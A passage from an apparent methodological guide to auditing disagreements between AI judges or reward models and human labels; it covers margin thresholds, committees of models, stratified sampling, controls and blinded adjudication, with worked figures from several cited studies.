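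The earlier formula for the odds of a label error explains why strong disagreements contain more of them. If the model gives the rejected response an accurate probability q of being better, its error rate on such pairs is 1 − q, and the odds that the label is wrong become

[q / (1 − q)] × [e / (1 − e)]

With a labeller error rate of e = 0.25, the label is wrong in 33% of disagreements when the model's confidence is q = 0.6, 50% at q = 0.75 and 75% at q = 0.9. The label is equally likely to be right or wrong when the model's confidence equals the labellers' accuracy.

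A high threshold therefore helps someone looking for wrong labels but hinders someone looking for model errors. Most disagreements below the break-even point are model errors, but many involve pairs so close that the error hardly matters. The model's confident mistakes are more worrying, and they are among the strong disagreements, where label errors outnumber them. No threshold can separate these mistakes from the label errors, so it makes sense to keep every pair and record its margin.

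A threshold can also distort the patterns a researcher later finds. If a reward model's preference for length produces wide margins and its factual mistakes produce narrow ones, a set that includes only wide-margin disagreements will make length look like the bigger problem.

The margins need careful interpretation because a reward model learns to predict which response labellers choose, not which is better. If labellers erred on a quarter of pairs of every kind, an accurate model would never give more than a 75% probability to either choice. A margin of 5.86 points, which corresponds to 99.7%, would then be too confident. Margins also vary in scale between models. It is safer to use them only to rank disagreements, with a threshold such as "the strongest fifth".

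Wang and colleagues also sorted the training pairs by average margin in favour of the chosen response, divided them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. Models trained on the third and fourth tenths from the bottom, where margins were around zero, predicted held-out labels at about chance, so the labels in those tenths evidently carry very little information. Models trained on the bottom two tenths did worse than chance, which means those labels conflict with the rest of the data. Label error could explain this, but so could labels from a minority of people with different tastes.

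### One model or a committee

A single reward model's disagreements depend partly on accidents of training, such as the order in which it saw the data. Wang and colleagues averaged these accidents out by giving each of their ten reward models the training pairs in a different random order and taking the mean score gap,

preference strength = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) / 10

where each d is one model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. They also computed the standard deviation, which measures how far the ten gaps spread around the mean. For the study-advice pair the mean is −5.86 and the standard deviation 0.75, so the models almost certainly all prefer the rejected response. For the pair about a running routine, the mean is 0.0027 and the standard deviation 0.22, so a single model's preference is close to a matter of luck.

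However, all ten models were trained on the same labels, so averaging can't remove errors they learned from those labels. Yeh and colleagues instead took eight existing reward models that scored well on RewardBench, a public benchmark, and counted how many agreed with each human label. They used outside models because these are less likely to have learned this dataset's errors.

| Reward models agreeing with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
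|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

The set contains 7.1% of the pairs if all eight must contradict the label, and 25.8% if only a majority must. The second figure is close to the share in Wang and colleagues' study.

The unanimous group contains many label errors. Yeh and colleagues relabelled 40 pairs from this group. Of the pairs where most of their annotators also rejected the original label, they classed 64% as plain mistakes by the first labeller. In another 18%, both responses were harmful, false or irrelevant. These percentages are rough because the sample was so small.

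Eight matching votes are weaker evidence than they appear, because the votes aren't independent. If they were, and every reward model were equally accurate on every pair, the two unanimous rows of the table would imply that 16% of the labels are wrong and that each model is right about 90% of the time. Such a committee would split four to four on only 0.4% of pairs, but Yeh and colleagues found that every possible split occurred on more than 5% of pairs. Some pairs are evidently hard for all the models, and on those pairs they tend to err together.

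They may also share biases, because developers typically train them on preference datasets such as UltraFeedback, and two models that learn from the same examples can pick up the same bias. If a common bias misled all eight models on 3% of pairs, and the label were right on three quarters of those, the unanimous group would contain about 22 model errors per 1,000 pairs. That is nearly a third of the 71 pairs per 1,000 that Yeh and colleagues found. The share was higher for Guo's 66 image classifiers, where about 39% of the labels that all of them contradicted were right. A ninth similar model would add little to the committee, so a model with different training data would probably be a better addition.

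To study a particular model, the researcher should build the set from that model's preferences and use the committee only to annotate it. If only that model contradicts the label, it has probably made an error of its own. If all nine models contradict the label, either the label is wrong or the models share a bias.

### When a pair has several labels

Some datasets have three or more labels for each pair, and researchers often reduce these to a majority vote. This throws away useful information. Suppose three labellers err independently at rate e. When they split two to one, the two opposing votes cancel out, and the majority is wrong with probability e, exactly as often as a single labeller. When all three agree, they are wrong with probability

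e³ / [ e³ + (1 − e)³ ]

When e = 0.25, a unanimous panel is wrong 3.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a split panel. If the model errs on 15% of pairs in both groups, label errors account for 65% of its disagreements with the majority of a split panel, but only 17% of its disagreements with a unanimous panel. The 17% figure is too low, because labellers who share a bias will be unanimously wrong more often than the formula implies.

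*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) separates cases where an AI judge opposed every annotator from cases where it opposed only a majority. Language models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. Each player was instructed to be greedy, fair or selfless. Three annotators and the judge, GPT-4o, then rated whether a player's written reasoning fitted its move and whether it fitted its assigned character, so the labels are ratings of consistency, not preferences. The judge contradicted the annotators' majority 88 times, opposing all three annotators in 37 cases (complete disagreement) and two of them in 51 (partial disagreement).

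Yadav and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to the judge, which they found would accept incoherent reasoning as long as the final move was valid. That explanation is more convincing for the 37 complete disagreements than for the 51 partial ones. Because the ratings were yes or no, an annotator had given the same rating as the judge in each partial disagreement. Questions about character produced 70 of the 88 disagreements, and the annotators also agreed least with each other on these questions. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.26 for proposers and 0.38 for responders, compared with 0.77 and 0.75 on whether the reasoning fitted the move.

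### The procedure

1. Decide whether the aim is to find a model's errors or to find wrong labels. Fix the version of the model, the prompt for an AI judge, and a copy of the instructions that the labellers followed.
2. Remove duplicate pairs and group the rest by prompt. Keep every individual label, including ties, and not just the majority vote.
3. Choose pairs that the model has not trained on. To study a finished reward model, use held-out pairs. To check a whole dataset for wrong labels, split it into four parts without dividing any prompt group, train on three parts, score the fourth, and rotate.
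4. With a reward model, store both scores and the gap between them. With an AI judge, allow ties, hide which response the labeller chose, ask in both orders, and store both verdicts with any stated probabilities.
5. Put each pair into one of five categories: agreement, disagreement, tie by the labeller, tie by the model, or a verdict that changed with the order. A pair with a tied human label goes into the third category whatever the model prefers. Report the size of all five.
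6. Rank the disagreements by margin and store the rank. Apply a threshold only when a particular use calls for one, and keep the pairs below it.
7. If other models are available, record how many of them agree with the label on each pair, and note which of them share training data with each other or with the model under study.
8. Where a pair has several labels, mark whether the model contradicts all the labellers or only a majority.
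9. Save one row per pair with the prompt, both responses, every label, the model's output in each order, the margin, the committee count and the category. Leave a blank column for the result of adjudication, and hide the label and the model's preference from whoever fills it in.

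## Choosing which cases to review

Careful review is slow, so researchers usually review only a sample of the disagreements. At the pace of the GDPval professionals, one person would need more than eight working weeks to review all 325 in the running example. How researchers choose the sample determines whether the results apply to the whole disagreement set or only to the cases they read.

### Why striking cases mislead

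Reviewing only the pairs on which the model contradicts the label most strongly does not establish how common label errors are among all the disagreements. Suppose a researcher reviews the 50 disagreements with the largest margins, out of 325, and finds that the label is wrong in 40. That 80% rate may not hold for the 275 unread cases, so the share of label errors among all 325 could be anything from 12%, if none of the unread cases is a label error, to 97%, if all of them are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives the general form of these limits. Drawing the cases at random narrows them, because the researcher then has reason to expect the unread cases to resemble the ones read.

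High-margin cases probably don't resemble the rest, because strong disagreements tend to contain more label errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared the answers of language models and crowd workers with an expert's and found the same pattern in labels of factual consistency rather than preference. Someone who reviews only the strongest disagreements will therefore tend to overestimate how often the label is wrong.

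Hand-picked cases are even worse for estimating how common an error is, because nobody knows what chance each case had of being picked. A researcher who suspects that a model favors lists, for example, will notice the pairs with lists. Such cases can still prove that an error happens.

### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every disagreement has the same chance of review, so the share of label errors in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole set. In a stratified sample, the researcher divides the set into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. Here a researcher has split the 325 disagreements by margin and reviewed 50 from each group.

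| Group | Pairs | Reviewed | Label errors found | Share | Estimated label errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High margin | 100 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 80 |
| Low margin | 225 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 135 |
| Total | 325 | 100 | 70 | | 215 |

An estimated 215 of the 325 pairs in the whole set, or 66%, are label errors. Dividing the 70 label errors found by the 100 reviews gives 70%, which is too high because high-margin pairs make up half the sample but less than a third of the set.

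Another way to get the same answer is to weight each reviewed pair by one divided by its chance of review. A high-margin pair had a chance of 50 in 100, so it counts as 2 pairs. A low-margin pair had a chance of 50 in 225, so it counts as 4.5. The total is 40 × 2 + 30 × 4.5 = 215. The margins don't have to be accurate probabilities, since we use them only to sort the pairs into groups. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) bases a study design on this idea. An AI rates every item, people rate some of them, and the researcher sets each item's chance of human review in advance, so the weights are known exactly.

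Weighting also lets a researcher review more of the cases that matter most without distorting the overall results. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, did this to check an AI judge that decided whether attempts to obtain harmful answers from a chatbot had succeeded. The judge scored each response from 0 to 1 and counted 0.5 or more as a success. One annotator labelled 250 responses, with extra ones from the score bands next to 0.5, where a small change in score reverses the verdict. Chen and colleagues then reweighted the results to represent the full data and estimated that human labels would move the measured success rates by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the condition. The annotator agreed with the judge on 80% of the 250 responses, but this unweighted figure probably understates agreement over all the responses, because hard cases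 were overrepresented in the sample.

### How many reviews to do

A different random sample would have given a slightly different answer from 66%. For each group, let W be its share of the set, N its number of pairs, n the number reviewed and p the share of label errors found. The variance of the estimate is the sum over the groups of

W² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

and its square root is the standard error, here 4.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 75%. The whole interval is above one half, so 100 reviews are enough to conclude that the label is wrong in most of these disagreements, and therefore that the labellers err more often than the model. The interval covers only the luck of the draw and assumes that the reviewers are right.

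The table shows how the interval narrows as reviews increase, assuming the same shares of label errors and reviews divided in proportion to group size. The last column is for a set of about 42,000 pairs, roughly the number in the helpful-and-harmless data whose labels Revel and colleagues' reward model disagreed with.

| Pairs reviewed | Interval, set of 325 | Interval, set of 42,000 |
|---|---|---|
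| 50 | ±12 points | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±9 points |
| 200 | ±4 points | ±6 points |
| 325 | 0 | ±5 points |

The precision of an estimate depends much more on the number of items reviewed than on the size of the set, unless reviewers check a large part of it. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), an AI pipeline classified a corpus of 19,405 items, and a human reviewer who could not see the AI's labels checked 1,000 of them. That is only 5% of the corpus, but the margin of error for a simple percentage is at most about 3 points.

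How the researcher divides the reviews among the groups also affects the precision of the estimate. With 100 reviews, the equal split in the example gives ±8.7 points, while a proportional split, with 31 high-margin and 69 low-margin pairs, gives ±7.6. A simple random sample with no groups gives ±7.8, so stratifying by margin gains almost nothing here. The equal split does measure the smaller group better, to within 8 points instead of 12.

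An equal split can add much more error when the groups differ greatly in size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviewed answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points for an equal split and 2.46 for a proportional one. It would have been about 2.8 points for a simple random sample of the same size, so the equal split was less accurate than not stratifying.

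In theory, the best split gives each group reviews in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of pairs in the group and p is its share of label errors. This favours groups that are large and mixed. If nearly every label in a group is wrong, a few reviews will establish that. The gain is often small. In the GPT-5.5 audits, this split reduced the error only from 2.46 to 2.41 points. Researchers also need an estimate of p beforehand, so they first review a pilot of perhaps ten pairs per group. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, requires researchers to fix the split using pilot data rather than the final results, because otherwise they could keep adding reviews to a group until its share of label errors looked right.

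Kim's formulas explain why grouping by margin helped so little. The saving in human ratings depends on R², the proportion of the variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings explain. With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 AI ratings, 65 human ratings are as informative as 200 would be without the AI. The AI saves no human work if R² is zero. In a disagreement set, the model contradicts the label on every pair, so distinguishing label errors from model errors requires information beyond its choice, such as the margin or the number of other models that agree. In the example, whether a pair is in the high-margin or the low-margin group explains only about 4% of the variation in who was right.

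### Controls from the agreement set

Reviewers should also judge a random sample of the pairs on which the model and the label agree. Researchers mix these controls in with the disagreements and present them the same way. The controls provide the only direct evidence of errors that the model and the label share, and researchers need that evidence to correct the model's measured accuracy.

However, a small control sample provides little information about shared errors. The running example has 675 pairs in the agreement set, about 37 of which are shared errors if the label and the model err independently. The last column gives the largest number of shared errors in the agreement set that is still plausible, at the 95% level, when reviewers find none in the sample.

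| Controls reviewed | Shared errors expected | Chance of finding none | Shared errors still plausible if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 32% | 92 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 10% | 47 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.2% | 18 |

Finding no shared errors in 40 controls would be good evidence against a strong common bias that produced 80 shared errors, but it would not rule out the 37 expected from independent mistakes. Finding none in 20 controls would rule out neither possibility. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, had the same limitation. A second model rechecked 40 verdicts and agreed with all of them, but the true rate of disagreement could still have been about 7%, while the effect under study was around 0.5%.

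Estimating the number of shared errors takes more controls than detecting that some exist. If reviewers find 5 shared errors in 100 controls, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%, or roughly 15 to 75 pairs in the agreement set. That is about as wide as the interval for label errors from the 100 reviewed disagreements. A researcher who wants the model's total error rate should therefore plan the controls from the start.

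Reviewers' mistakes distort the results for the agreement set, which serves as the control, far more than those for the disagreement set. Suppose reviewers choose the wrong response on 5% of pairs. In the disagreement set, they would report 65% label errors instead of 66%. In the agreement set, they would reverse about 10% of the labels, although only 5.5% are wrong, and nearly half of the apparent errors shared by the model and the label would be reviewer mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a formula that removes this distortion, but it requires knowing the reviewers' error rates, and doing more reviews doesn't help estimate them.

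The controls also show how readily reviewers call a pair too close to decide. If they do this for 40% of the disagreements, the responses may be similar or the reviewers may be reluctant to choose. Reluctance is the more likely explanation if they also do it for 35% of the controls, but if they do it for only 5%, the disputed pairs are probably closer than the controls.

These explanations are hard to separate when groups of reviewers judge different cases. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compared several groups of people who checked medical text for errors. First-pass annotators mostly found no error, while the medical experts and fact-checkers who adjudicated mostly found one. But the groups judged different parts of the data, so the adjudicators may have been stricter or may have received text with more errors.

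Finally, controls keep reviewers from knowing that a given case is disputed. A reviewer who knows this may look for reasons to overturn the label or assume that the pair is difficult. A few controls provide only limited protection. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had 20 controls among 183 items, so a reviewer who assumed that any given item was disputed would have been right about eight times in nine.

### Targeted selection

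When the aim is to improve a model rather than measure something, researchers can ask people to review the cases where a correction is likely to help most.

In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) look for conflicts between a reward model and the policy, the language model that the reward model helps to train. The two conflict when the policy is unlikely to produce a response that the reward model scores highly, or likely to produce one that it scores low. People label the cases only after they are selected, so these conflicts are not a disagreement set in the sense used here, but the reasoning behind the selection is similar.

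The method samples several responses to a prompt, eight in the main experiments, and measures conflict in two ways. For each response, it calculates how far the reward is above or below the average for that prompt, in standard deviations, and does the same for the logarithm of the policy's probability. The conflict score is the gap between the two. A response with a reward 1.5 standard deviations above average and a log-probability 0.5 below average scores 2. The method also compares how the two models rank the eight responses, using

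(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If the rankings agree poorly and the average conflict score is high, the prompt and its responses go to review. The new feedback retrains the reward model, which then trains the policy.

Liu and colleagues tested this with a small policy and a smaller reward model, each trained on only part of the data. GPT-4o stood in for the human reviewers, and a separate reward model scored the final policy. These are the results at the strictest conflict threshold.

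| Extra feedback | Helpfulness score (higher is better) | Harm score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.32 | 3.92 |
| Randomly chosen responses | 1.06 | −1.46 |
| The same number of high-conflict responses | 3.31 | −3.53 |

Choosing by conflict clearly beat choosing at random. Liu and colleagues also report that stricter thresholds worked better even though they selected fewer responses. But random selections of the same sizes improved too, with harm scores falling from 2.04 at the loosest threshold to −1.46 at the strictest, so a better choice of conflicts can't explain all of the improvement. The method also treats agreement between policy and reward model as low-risk, so if both favour the same bad response, nobody reviews it.

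*RLTHF* uses the reward model's margin to choose which pairs people relabel. GPT-4o first labels all the pairs, a reward model trains on those labels, and people then relabel pairs on which the reward model gives GPT-4o's choice little support. After several rounds, with human labels for 6% of the helpful-and-harmless data, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs had risen from 74.7% to 89.6%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times that of random selection on this data, and 5.3 times on a dataset of summaries. Real reviewers might achieve less, because *RLTHF* reversed some of the datasets' own labels and used the result as its "human" labels, which made them unusually consistent.

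Targeted samples are useful for fixing labels because reviewers find more errors. In the running example, reviewing all 100 high-margin pairs would find about 80 label errors, compared with 66 in a random 100. The same sample can't measure the whole set, because the 225 low-margin pairs had no chance of being reviewed. Reweighting can't correct for this, because a pair's weight is one divided by its chance of review, which is zero for these pairs.

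One compromise is to favour some pairs while giving every pair a reasonable chance of review. Reviewing 80 high-margin pairs and 45 others, drawn at random within each group, would find about 91 label errors and estimate their overall share to within 9 percentage points. A simple random sample of 125 would find about 83 errors and estimate the share to within 6.5 points. The chances shouldn't be too unequal, because a pair with a 1% chance of review counts as 100 pairs if it is drawn, nearly a third of this set. It is often simpler to review a random sample first, calculate the percentages from that sample alone, and spend the remaining time on targeted cases.

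## Deciding who was right

In adjudication, reviewers classify each disagreement as a label error, a model error or a pair without a winner, so every conclusion drawn from the set depends on how well the reviewers judge. The main precautions are simple, though even careful researchers skip some of them.

### What reviewers see and what they record

Someone reviewing the pair about a dog's Christmas present should not know which reply the labeller chose or which the reward models preferred. They should see the question and the two replies in random order, headed "Response 1" and "Response 2", with nothing to show whether the pair is a disagreement or a control. A script or a colleague keeps the file that links the verdicts to the labels.

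The reviewer should see the pairs in random order. If all the high-margin disagreements come first, the reviewer may decide that the label is wrong in most of the early cases and start to expect the same of later ones.

Reviewers need the instructions that the labellers had. If the labellers were told to pick the more harmless reply and the reviewers pick the more helpful one, the reviewers will mistake the difference in instructions for many label errors.

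The form should let reviewers say that neither response is better. Once the researcher links the verdicts back to the labels, a verdict on a disagreement means something different from a verdict on a control.

| Reviewer's verdict | Disagreement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The response the labeller rejected is better | Label error | Shared error |
| The response the labeller chose is better | Model error | Label and model both right |
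| Both are acceptable, or neither is | No winner | No winner |
| Cannot tell | Unresolved | Unresolved |

Without the third and fourth options, reviewers have to guess when a disagreement has no winner. If 100 of 325 disagreements are like this, reviewers will record about 50 as label errors and 50 as model errors, and nobody will be able to identify those 100 cases afterwards.

At least two people should judge each pair before they discuss it, so that their rate of agreement can be used to estimate how often they are wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, two researchers reviewed disputed labels of factual consistency and gave the same answer 75.7% of the time. If they erred independently and equally often, each was wrong on about 14% of these cases, which is not obviously better than the labels they were checking. But when two such reviewers agree, they are both wrong only about 2.6%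 of the time, so the discussion can concentrate on the cases where they differ.

Discussion raised the agreement to 93.2%. Of the changes, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one reviewer had found a contradiction that the other had missed. The agreement therefore probably didn't rise just because someone gave way. Deference would more likely have produced changes in both directions, unless the stricter reviewer was also the more insistent one. Both sets of verdicts are worth saving so that others can check this.

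Finally, researchers should write the protocol before anyone reviews a case. It should specify the sample, the instructions, how to settle split verdicts, how to count undecided cases and the main figure to report. Reviewers of GPT-6's disagreements with a benchmark found 2 label errors, 5 model errors and 17 undecided cases. They therefore found the label wrong in 8% of all the disagreements, or in 29% of those they could decide. A researcher who chooses between these figures after seeing them can make the labels look good or bad.

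### Keeping the model's reasons out of sight

An AI judge often writes a fluent paragraph to support its verdict. A reviewer who reads that paragraph first tends to start from its conclusion and look for reasons to agree, which psychologists call anchoring.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early check that was open to this problem. GPT-4 and human experts had both judged chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. People also read GPT-4's reasoning and considered whether it was reasonable. This can show whether an explanation is convincing, but it is a poor way to find out who was right, because someone who adopts GPT-4's view may have noticed a real flaw in a response or may just have found the explanation persuasive.

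In an example from the same work, a user asks how bond purchases by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, affect daily life. One response mostly repeats itself. The other gives three examples, starting with the claim that mortgages and car loans may become more expensive. This is backwards, since bond purchases normally push interest rates down. GPT-4 preferred the second response, which is reasonable given the alternative, but it also called that response "relevant and accurate". A reviewer who read this assessment first would have had less reason to check the economics and could have missed the error.

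The responses themselves can mislead models in a similar way. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It even misjudged an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the failures to 6, and a reference solution reduced them to 3. Current models do far better at this, but human reviewers should use the same remedy and work out what a good answer would contain before reading either response.

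### What two experts found in four datasets

The review in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* followed most of these rules, and its results show how much the share of label errors can vary. Its labels record factual consistency, not preference. Each label marks whether a text is consistent with the source text it is based on. The paper took 160 examples from each of four public datasets: news summaries (MNBM), replies in a conversation (BEGIN), claims about Wikipedia passages (VitaminC) and paraphrases (PAWS).

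GPT-4 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, each judged every example with four prompts. The ensemble's answer was based on the average of their probabilities. Two of the study's authors then reviewed the examples where that answer contradicted the label. They reviewed the examples separately and in shuffled order, without seeing the label or the model's answer, and then discussed their differences. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

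| Dataset | Disagreements in 160 examples | Label errors | Other disagreements | Label-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 63 (39.4%) | 27 (16.9%) | 36 | 43% |
| BEGIN | 55 (34.4%) | 34 (21.2%) | 21 | 62% |
| VitaminC | 28 (17.5%) | 13 (8.1%) | 15 | 46% |
| PAWS | 36 (22.5%) | 10 (6.2%) | 26 | 28% |
| All four | 182 | 84 | 98 | 46% |

The other disagreements are nearly all model errors. BEGIN is the only dataset where the labels erred more often than the ensemble, so it is the only one where most disagreements were label errors. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the label-error share is about 16% to 44% for PAWS and 49% to 73% for BEGIN. The intervals don't overlap, so the share does differ between the two datasets, and a share measured on one dataset is a poor guess for another.

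Many of the label errors are obvious once pointed out. In BEGIN, a source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply is that she is the nominee in 2016. The reply is labeled inconsistent, but the ensemble gave it a 98% probability of being consistent, and the experts agreed with the ensemble. In PAWS, a sentence about a man born with his twin Charles became one about his "twin father Charles". The pair is labeled a faithful paraphrase, but the ensemble gave it a 4% chance of being one.

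The ensemble's confidence helped to identify wrong labels. When it was more than 95% confident in an answer that contradicted the label, over two thirds of the labels were wrong. The experts sided with the ensemble significantly more often than with the label only in the most confident group. Even there, a substantial minority of the labels were correct, so reversing every label without review would have introduced errors.

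Correcting the labels also changed how models compared with each other. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the original labels, fell from 76% to 73%, and dropped from second to eighth among nine models on a related measure. GPT-4's rise partly reflects the study's design, because the experts reviewed only cases where the ensemble disagreed with the label. DeBERTa's fall is harder to attribute to the design. On the examples whose labels the experts reversed, 58% of the texts were consistent with their source, but the model called only 36% of them consistent, apparently because it had learned the original labellers' habit of rejecting too many texts.

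### Two judges, one set of labels

A weak model and a strong one can disagree with the same labels for different reasons. *JEV-as-a-Judge*, published in September 2026, shows this directly because people reviewed two judges' disagreements with the labels on the same items. JEV is a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no explanation. The other judge, GPT-6 Astra, is an OpenAI model that cost 277 times as much per verdict.

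The items came from three benchmarks. RewardBench contains preference pairs with labels of mixed origin. HaluEval contains short answers to questions, each labelled for whether a supplied piece of evidence supports it. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built the third, *JudgeBench*, by having GPT-4o answer hard questions in academic subjects, logic, maths and programming several times each. They checked the answers against known solutions and kept 350 questions with at least one right and one wrong response to pair. The JudgeBench and HaluEval labels therefore concern correctness, not preference.

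At least one of the two judges contradicted the label on 163 of the 990 items. A member of the research team reviewed these items and 20 controls without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, or knowing which items were controls. The reviewer could use reference works, calculators and code, but no AI assistant. For pairs, the reviewer could choose either response, judge both or neither acceptable, or answer "cannot determine".

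JEV and GPT-6 gave different verdicts on 69 JudgeBench pairs. The review supported GPT-6 on 57, JEV on one, and neither on 11. GPT-6's lead over JEV was therefore real, at 16.0 percentage points, slightly more than the 14.6 measured with the labels.

The result on HaluEval was almost the opposite. Both judges contradicted the label on 26 answers, and the evidence did not support the label on 24 of them. Usually, the answer was labeled hallucinated even though the evidence supported it. Measured against the original labels, JEV made 30 errors on 240 answers and GPT-6 made 32. After the labels were corrected, JEV had 10 errors and GPT-6 had 4, so GPT-6, which had looked slightly worse, was clearly better.

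The published counts can also be sorted by judge, which gives the contents of each judge's disagreement set.

| Judge and benchmark | Disagreements with the label | Label wrong | Judge wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV on JudgeBench | 75 | 1 | 60 | 14 |
| GPT-6 on JudgeBench | 24 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| JEV on HaluEval | 30 | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 on HaluEval | 32 | 28 | 3 | 1 |

On JudgeBench, 80% of JEV's disagreements were its own errors, compared with 21% of GPT-6's on the same labels. On most of GPT-6's other disagreements, the reviewer could not choose between the pair. A developer studying GPT-6's errors would have found five usable examples among its 24 disagreements.

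The HaluEval rows also show some errors that JEV shared with the labellers. JEV's corrected total was 10 errors. Of these, 5 were confirmed among its disagreements, and 1 was a disagreement that stayed undecided and so kept its label. On the other 4, JEV had agreed with a wrong label, and these were found only because GPT-6 contradicted the same labels. Reviewing the disagreements of a second, better model can therefore find errors that the first model shares with the labellers, although it can't find errors that all three share.

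RewardBench is the closest of the three to ordinary preference data, and the review was much less decisive there. The judges differed on 29 pairs, and the review favored GPT-6 on 17, JEV on 5, and neither on 7. On the 14 pairs where both judges contradicted the label, the review upheld the label on 4, reversed it on 5, and left 5 undecided.

These results depend heavily on one person's judgment. The protocol called for a second human reviewer, but the team used an AI, Claude Fable 5.1, instead and recorded the change. The AI and the human reviewer differed on 39 items, which were decided by one of the authors, who had seen the overall results so far but not the labels of individual items. The review reversed none of the 20 controls and left two undecided, which is some reassurance that the reviewer was not overturning labels too freely. An occasional mistake would hardly affect the 57-to-1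 result. But a different reviewer could have reached noticeably different numbers on RewardBench, where the result was 17 to 5 and the human and the AI agreed on only 58% of the items reviewed.

### Letting a stronger model decide

Expert time is scarce, so researchers may want a better model to settle the disputes. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tried this on a sample of disputed grades. Experts had graded 1,000 written proofs for problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad from 0 to 7, and a grade of 6 or more counted as a pass. Three inexpensive models graded the same proofs using a reference solution, and their joint verdict was a pass only if all three passed the proof.

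This rule contradicted the experts on 121 proofs, passing 45 that they had failed and failing 76 that they had passed. Grayzel had GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the three, regrade 40 of these proofs without seeing the earlier grades.

| Type of dispute | Proofs graded again | GPT-5.5 sided with the judges | GPT-5.5 sided with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges passed, expert failed | 25 of 45 | 10 | 15 |
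| Judges failed, expert passed | 15 of 76 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 40 of 121 | 18 | 22 |

The sample contains more than half of the first type and only a fifth of the second. Weighting each type by its real size raises the judges' share from 45% to 48%. With 40 proofs, the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

If GPT-5.5 were always right, this would mean that the cheap judges and the experts were wrong about equally often. But its explanations suggest that the disagreements were usually about the grading standard. GPT-5.5 typically accepted the outline of a proof and then based its verdict on a single technical question, such as whether a competitor may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Greater mathematical skill can't settle such a question, but a written rule that graders apply to every proof could.

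Many of the disputes also came from the scale. The instructions allowed the models only the grades 0, 1, 6 and 7. Of the 45 proofs that the judges passed and the experts failed, 32 had an expert grade of 4 or 5. A judge that rated such a proof as mostly right with a gap had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 is a pass. GPT-5.5 used the same scale, so where it sided with the expert on these proofs, it gave a 0 or a 1. It agreed that the proof should fail but not on how good the proof was. Grayzel puts the average difference in grades at 2.9 points. Such disputes can arise even when neither party has misread anything, so it helps to check that the labellers and the model could give the same answers before reviewing their disagreements.

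A second model's support is also weaker evidence when the two models share mistakes. In the running example, 65% of the 325 disagreements are label errors. If a second model picks the better response 85% of the time and its errors are independent of the first model's, its support for the first model raises the probability of a label error from 65% to 91%. If it instead repeats 60% of the first model's errors, the overlap that Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, its support raises the probability only to 73%. The second model would then contradict the label in 76% of the disagreements, well above the 65% in which the label is actually wrong.

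Some results in *JEV-as-a-Judge* suggest that the overlap is largest where a reviewer most needs an independent opinion. The researchers sorted items by how many of 13 other AI judges contradicted the label. On the 311 items where at least 10 did, JEV and GPT-6 each matched the label only 9.6% of the time. Many of those labels look doubtful, but another model's vote would add very little evidence, because it would almost certainly contradict the label whether the label was wrong or the models shared a misconception.

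How well an AI can stand in for a human reviewer also seems to depend on the task. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the same verdict as the human reviewer on 93% of the HaluEval items, 84% of the JudgeBench items and 58% of the RewardBench items. The first two tasks have correct answers that a careful reader can work out. RewardBench concerns preferences, and there the AI's verdict was a weak guide to the human reviewer's.

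A model can still help a human reviewer. It can recheck the cases and flag those where its verdict differs, so that a person looks again. It can also produce evidence that someone can check without trusting the model, such as a test that a program fails, a counterexample to a step in a proof, or the sentence in a source that contradicts a claim. The reviewer should see this material only after recording a first verdict, so that it doesn't anchor their judgment.

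### Biases that reviewers share with labellers

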